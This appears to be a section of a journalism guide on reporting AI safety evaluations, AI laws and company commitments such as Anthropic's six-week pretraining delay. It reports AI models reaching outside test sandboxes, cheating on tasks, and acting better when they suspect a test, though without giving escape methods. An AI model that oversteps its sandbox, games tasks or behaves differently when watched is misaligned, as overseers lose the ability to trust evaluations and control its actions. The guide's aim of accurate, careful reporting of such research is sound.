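A reporter also has to find out what the 3.1 per cent measures. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that also uses weakened sandboxes. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. If the 3.1 per cent comes from this test or a similar one, it probably leaves out many cases in which the model got out and did nothing wrong. "Escaped in 3.1 per cent of tests" would then be false. The figure also does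 not mean that the model oversteps in 3.1 per cent of ordinary jobs, because the testers set out to tempt it.

### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, but the suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's automated audit linked awareness of a test to one of the model's choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little indication of how the choices changed, so Mythos 5.2's 3.1 per cent rate of overstepping could mean very different things. Suppose the model never oversteps when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in 43 per cent of the scenarios, it must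 have overstepped in 5.4 per cent of the others (3.1 / 0.57). If it suspected a test in 90 per cent, it must have overstepped in 31 per cent of the others (3.1 / 0.1). The assumption is extreme, the 43 per cent comes from a different set of tests and the 90 per cent is invented, but the sums show why a low score is weaker evidence when a model often suspects a test.

There is some direct evidence that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Fable models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference with Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). The work took a couple of days and used one artificial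 task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told an agent only that it was being evaluated. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved the results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. So a model that infers it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual, depending on what it infers the test is for. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they detected the test. Reporters can't settle that, but they should tell readers the question is open.

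### One result written two ways

A hurried reporter might write:

> Anthropic's newest AI model has learned to stay within its limits. Claude Mythos 5.2 broke the rules in only 3.1 per cent of tests, a fall of 92 per cent. The company rates the risk of dangerous behaviour as low.

With the limitations in the same paragraph as the result, the story might read:

> Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest AI model, used files or login details from outside its test environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios designed to tempt it to do so. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent, but Opus 5.5 had already reduced the figure to 3.3 per cent. The new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, which makes its behaviour in real work harder for Anthropic to predict. The company rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, as it did in September.

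The hurried version opens by describing the model's character, whereas the other version opens with what the model did and under what conditions. "Has learned" also implies that Anthropic knows why the score is low, but better training is only one possible explanation.

The second line of the hurried version gives a percentage fall without naming the earlier model, and readers will probably assume it was the latest one. With both baselines, they can see that most of the improvement came before Mythos 5.2. The hurried version also omits the sentence about suspicion, so readers have no reason to doubt that the model will behave in their office as it did in the test.

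Both versions end with the company's risk rating, "low". Anthropic had raised it from "very low" after the summer's incidents and did not lower it again after the good score in November. But when "low" follows "a fall of 92 per cent", it sounds like the result of that fall. A reporter who wrote that the risk had fallen by 92 per cent would be more optimistic than the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a critical outside review of the company's safety documents, complains that such ratings come down to "vibes" but tentatively agrees with this one.

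Putting the limitation next to the result protects readers who stop after a paragraph, and it needn't take much space. The two-sentence summary of Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR, mentions that Anthropic and OpenAI are working more with outside evaluators, then raises doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

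Even the better version is not yet a solutions story, because it reports a score but not what anyone did to achieve it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested simple measures that people who deploy agents can take, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. Some measures cut how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 per cent. That figure is the best case, and the tests took place in the same artificial settings. But a story about these measures would have a response, evidence and something that other companies could copy.

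### A finding that is not yet a remedy

Some of the most interesting alignment research has not yet made anyone safer. A language model contains many "neurons", small units that each turn a set of numbers into one number. On the standard view, a typical neuron is involved in several unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little by studying it alone. Suppose a research group studies one open model and estimates that, contrary to this view, about 90 per cent of its neurons each have one main function.

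If that held up, researchers might more easily see what a model is doing internally, and perhaps notice when it is deceiving someone. But detecting deception would take much more. Researchers could know that a neuron has one main job without knowing what that job is, and even knowing every neuron's job would not explain how the neurons combine to produce a plan. The estimate also leaves one neuron in ten without a single main job, and some of those could be involved in a deception.

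Such a finding fails the Solutions Journalism Network's test for the same reason as an untried proposal: there is no effect to report. It can still make a good science story, as long as the reporter presents it as something researchers have learned and not as something that makes anyone safer:

> Single neurons inside AI models may be easier to understand than researchers thought. A research group estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open model have one main function. The finding could help researchers build tools for spotting deception, but it covers only one model and does not provide such a tool.

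A shorter version might read, "Scientists can now read an AI's mind, which could stop it from deceiving us." "Can now" presents an estimate about neurons as an ability that nobody has demonstrated, and "could stop" encourages readers to feel protected by a tool that the finding doesn't provide. The longer version also uses "could", but includes what is missing.

The reporter can also tell readers which results to look for next. Researchers would have to find the neurons involved in a known deception and use them to catch deceptive models they hadn't studied. They would then have to show that the method works on a deployed model and that further training doesn't teach the model to evade it. Whichever result comes first would be a reason to return to the subject, and possibly the start of a solutions story.

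## Reporting laws, government testing and company commitments

News coverage of a law can also begin long before the law makes anyone safer. Reporters cover it when a minister proposes it, when parliament passes it and when it takes effect, and each story can sound as if the government has just dealt with the problem.

Suppose a country wants to stop criminals from cloning people's voices to trick their relatives into sending money, so it decides that voice-cloning services must get the consent of anyone whose voice they copy. The law then has to go through six steps.

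| Step | What has happened | Evidence a reporter can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A minister promises the law | The speech or draft bill |
| Adopted | Parliament passes it | The vote and the final text |
| In force | Services have to obey it | The starting date in the law |
| Complied with | Services ask for consent | Inspections, audits, or a reporter's own attempt to clone a colleague's voice |
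| Changing conduct | Services refuse clones they would once have made | Records or tests from before and after |
| Reducing harm | Fewer people lose money to cloned voices | Fraud figures from before and after, ideally also from places without the law |

A reporter can confirm the first three steps from public documents in an afternoon. The other three matter most to someone whose mother might get such a call, but confirming them takes months and costs money.

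Compliance is easy to mistake for a change in conduct. A service that already asked for consent complies without changing anything. Another might add a box marked "I have permission", which fraudsters can tick too. Even a real change in conduct may not reduce harm, because criminals can switch to software that runs on their own computers.

The steps don't always happen in order. Companies sometimes change their products before a law takes effect. A company can also announce and adopt its own commitment in a single sentence, and often no inspector checks whether it keeps that commitment.

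Reporters can say in a few words what stage a measure has reached. "Parliament has passed a law that will require consent from July" is longer than "New law targets voice-cloning fraud", but readers can see from it that they are not yet protected. A solutions story also needs evidence that the measure has had an effect, which rarely exists until someone has checked what companies are doing.

### A six-week delay

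On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. In it, he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, before developers refine how the model behaves.

Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the pause. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*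 (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety-related projects.

The company has announced and adopted this measure, but the public has only the company's word that it is complying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and was moving on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause, but neither offered evidence. A reporter could ask the "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

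The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which estimates how much the delay would slow AI down. In the group's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks.

The result assumes that Anthropic delays a pretraining run without stopping its research and development. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) help explain why the figure is so small in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, which examines a related proposal to limit how good companies can make their pretrained models. They point out that researchers would keep finding better training methods during such a limit, so a company could catch up quickly once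 it ended. Companies could also keep improving their existing models through later stages of training.

Amodei announced a second measure in the same essay. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project expects both to do more than the delay. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimated the effect of limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities.

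| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
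| 15 per cent limit on computing power for capabilities | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it recurs each time a company trains a better model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These figures deserve the same scrutiny as the company's. They all come from one group or its model, so they don't confirm one another, and the waiting-period figures assume that the wait applies the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland calls the uncertainty high. The group also has a position in the debate, since it wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Still, its estimate is more useful to readers than a critic's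 metaphor, which gives them no estimate to examine. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, memorably compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car near the Grand Canyon from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

A reporter who treated the figure of two to three days as the whole result could mislead readers. Amodei's main stated reason for the delay was to improve security and alignment. If the extra weeks prevent the theft of a dangerous model, they will have been very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day. Showing that would require different evidence, such as a report from outside specialists who tried to steal the weights before and after the improvements.

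But Amodei also presented the delay as part of slowing down. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and suggested that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Three days is less than 1 per cent of a year. A story that meets all four criteria has to include both purposes:

> Anthropic says it has put off training its next AI model by at least six weeks, until January, to protect the model better against theft and make it more likely to behave as intended. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It is too early to know whether the extra time will make the model safer, and it will probably do little to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that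 wants a much longer slowdown, estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues. Other companies could get more from waiting before they use each new model to help build the next, which Anthropic will try for 14 days at a time. The group estimates that if this became a lasting rule, AI would take over AI research about two weeks later.

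The story acknowledges that its evidence is a forecast, which is weaker than the crime figures from Denver. Its lesson for other companies is that repeatedly limiting how they use new models may slow AI more than a single late start.

Reporters didn't have most of this information on the day. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, appeared before Lifland's estimate. It gave Amodei's reasons and noted that Anthropic might extend the delay. It also reported an outside estimate that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gives readers a sense of how much can happen in six weeks. The headline is less helpful because "over safety concerns" could suggest that something had gone wrong.

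The article also mentions that Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier and that its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's price can't show why investors bought, but readers should know that a company describing its own caution has a financial interest in how investors see it.

In January, reporters can follow up by asking whether pretraining has started, what Anthropic improved in the meantime and who checked. To make such answers easier to verify, Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor confirm it. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 4 per cent for other research, such as safety. If a company announced a pause and moved the idle computers to other capabilities work, the next disclosure would show it.

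### One amendment, two stories

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began applying a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The European Commission announced the change that month in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and comes from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

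The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date is for uses such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A reporter in a hurry could write either of these:

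> AI apps that undress people in photographs are illegal throughout the European Union from today. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

The European Union has put off its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028, which gives companies more time to prepare.

Both are accurate. Someone who reads only the story about the ban will probably think that the EU is getting tougher on AI, and may assume that the Act already protects them when an employer's software rejects their application. Someone who reads only about the postponement may think that the EU has given in to companies and that nothing in the Act applies yet. The first reader is too reassured and the second too discouraged, because each has half of one decision. A better version would put the halves together:

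The European Union has banned AI apps that undress people in photographs, but the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed other protections. Companies that sell AI for screening job applicants now have until December 2027 to meet duties that would have applied last August. The ban took effect on 2 December, and it is too early to tell whether the apps are disappearing.

This version also gives the stage each measure has reached. That takes some care in the EU, where a law can "enter into force" months before people have to obey all of it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, but the ban did not apply until December. Between those dates, a headline saying the ban was "in force" would have been legally correct but would have misled almost everyone except lawyers.

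Coverage should also explain the postponement. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, arguing that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. Readers may not be convinced, but without this explanation the delay looks like pure neglect. Reporters should ask how close the standards are to completion, because any still unfinished in autumn 2027 could lead to calls for another delay.

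To find out whether the ban works, reporters need a record from before it took effect, or at least from its first days. They could list 50 nudification services that were open to European customers in November and check in March how many still are. They needn't upload anyone's photograph, because a service's sales page usually shows whether it still accepts customers from the EU. A fall from 50 to 20 would show that services had changed their conduct, but not that fewer people were being humiliated, because the remaining 20 might have taken the others' customers and some people will make the images with software on their own computers. To measure harm, reporters would need figures from schools, police or victims' helplines, and even those can rise for a good reason, such as victims learning that the law now protects them.

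### When the government won't release the evidence

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. In early November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not provide information about how the framework works. A reporter who relied on the order alone could easily write a hopeful story in which officials now check dangerous models before the public can use them.

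Governments can have good reason to keep test results secret. A detailed report on how a model helped officials plan a cyberattack could also help an attacker. It is harder to see why the government would need to hide how many models it tested. Reporters should say what officials withheld and what reason they gave, if any. Their tone should not imply that the framework has failed, because officials might refuse to publish results whether the tests went well, went badly or never took place.

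*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a useful example of how to disclose redactions. It opens by summarizing what Anthropic removed, which included most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know how much of the argument they have to take on trust.

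A reporter covering the American framework has less to work with than METR, whose staff had seen the evidence, but can still observe some of the government's conduct from outside. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order rules out a licensing requirement, but Lawfare concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

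These events change the story. Officials have influenced what companies release, so a reporter who calls the arrangement purely voluntary is understating their power. But the events don't show whether the government picked the right models or whether the restrictions made anyone safer. An honest account might read:

The American government wants access to the most powerful AI models up to 30 days before their release. It calls this voluntary, though in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for almost three weeks. The government has refused to release information about its testing arrangements, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

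The reporter can then ask people who are free to answer. AI companies can say whether they gave officials a model, how long officials had it and whether they changed anything as a result. Members of Congress can ask for figures. The reporter can also request records under freedom of information law and publish the date and wording of any refusal. If three companies say they changed a model after government tests, that is some evidence that the tests had an effect. But companies have an interest in seeming cooperative, so the reporter should ask what they changed.

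### Comparing places with different rules

Researchers could compare Denver streets that had the van with streets that did not. For AI laws, the nearest equivalent is to compare countries or states with different rules. Suppose helplines in an EU country receive 40 reports of fake nudes per 100,000 teenagers in the year before the ban and 30 in the year after. In a similar country without a ban, reports fall from 38 to 34. Reports fell by four without the ban, so the best rough estimate of its effect is a fall of six, not ten.

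The estimate depends on the assumption that both countries would otherwise have followed the same path. A school campaign or a new way of recording complaints in one country could produce the same numbers. Governments also tend to pass laws where a problem is already getting attention, and attention changes both behaviour and reporting.

Comparing countries is also harder because AI services cross borders. If an app shuts down worldwide because of the European ban, reports will fall in the comparison country too, and the ban will look less effective than it was. If the app instead looks for new customers outside the EU, the problem will get worse in the comparison country, and the ban will look more effective than it was. Reporters can partly account for this by asking the companies whether they changed their product everywhere or only for European users.

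Reporters can compare how companies behave under each set of rules, even though they can't compare catastrophes that have never happened. They could ask what share of new models outside experts test before release, or how quickly companies report serious incidents. They also have to compare measures at the same stage. It is hard to rank an EU duty that starts to apply in December 2027 against an American framework that has already changed a release, and "Europe regulates while America relies on volunteers" is partly wrong about both places.

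The United States could provide many such comparisons of its own, because states have led AI regulation there, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Congress may decide whether a federal law should override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Pre-emption would leave fewer differences between states to study. A story about it could mention this drawback, which has to be weighed against other considerations, such as what companies spend to follow many different laws.

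### What is still open, and to whom

A reporter can tell readers which of these decisions they can influence. Anthropic decides whether it starts pretraining in January, but American readers elect the politicians who decide whether Congress passes a law on testing or overrides state laws. Explaining this also makes readers less likely to leave safety to the company just because the story was about the company.

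The useful facts about a pending decision are usually who decides, when, what would change and how people can take part. If a consultation is open, the reporter can give its closing date and say where to send a response. If a law has passed, the date authorities can start enforcing it matters more to most readers than the date it was signed. If no vote is scheduled, the story should say so, because readers might otherwise think a decision on the proposal is imminent.

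Telling readers how to act on a bill becomes advocacy when the reporter also tells them which outcome to want. A reporter can write "Senators vote on compulsory testing on 9 March, and their offices accept comments until then", which helps supporters and opponents equally. "You have until 9 March to tell your senator to make AI safe" helps only supporters and implies that the bill would make AI safe, which is disputed. A reporter can check a draft by asking whether an opponent of the bill would find it as useful as a supporter would.

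A newsroom can also advocate through its choice of which decisions to cover. If it printed the closing date of every consultation on stricter rules but never did so for consultations on looser ones, it would be campaigning, even if each notice were neutral. It should cover both by the same standard, such as how many people the decision affects and how soon.

The debate over Amodei's essay shows why reducing a decision to two sides is also risky. Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier. He wants the law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but sees room for federal rules to override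 state ones on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. Lifland supports the testing and the evaluators, but thinks the risks can't become very small without many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. An opponent might argue that the law would protect large companies from smaller rivals that can't afford the tests.

A reporter can cover these positions without choosing between them by explaining that Amodei runs a company the law would regulate, that his outline is a proposal and not a bill before Congress, and which parts of it the others dispute. Readers would then know what to ask a candidate, whether they want the government to go further than Amodei proposes or to do nothing.
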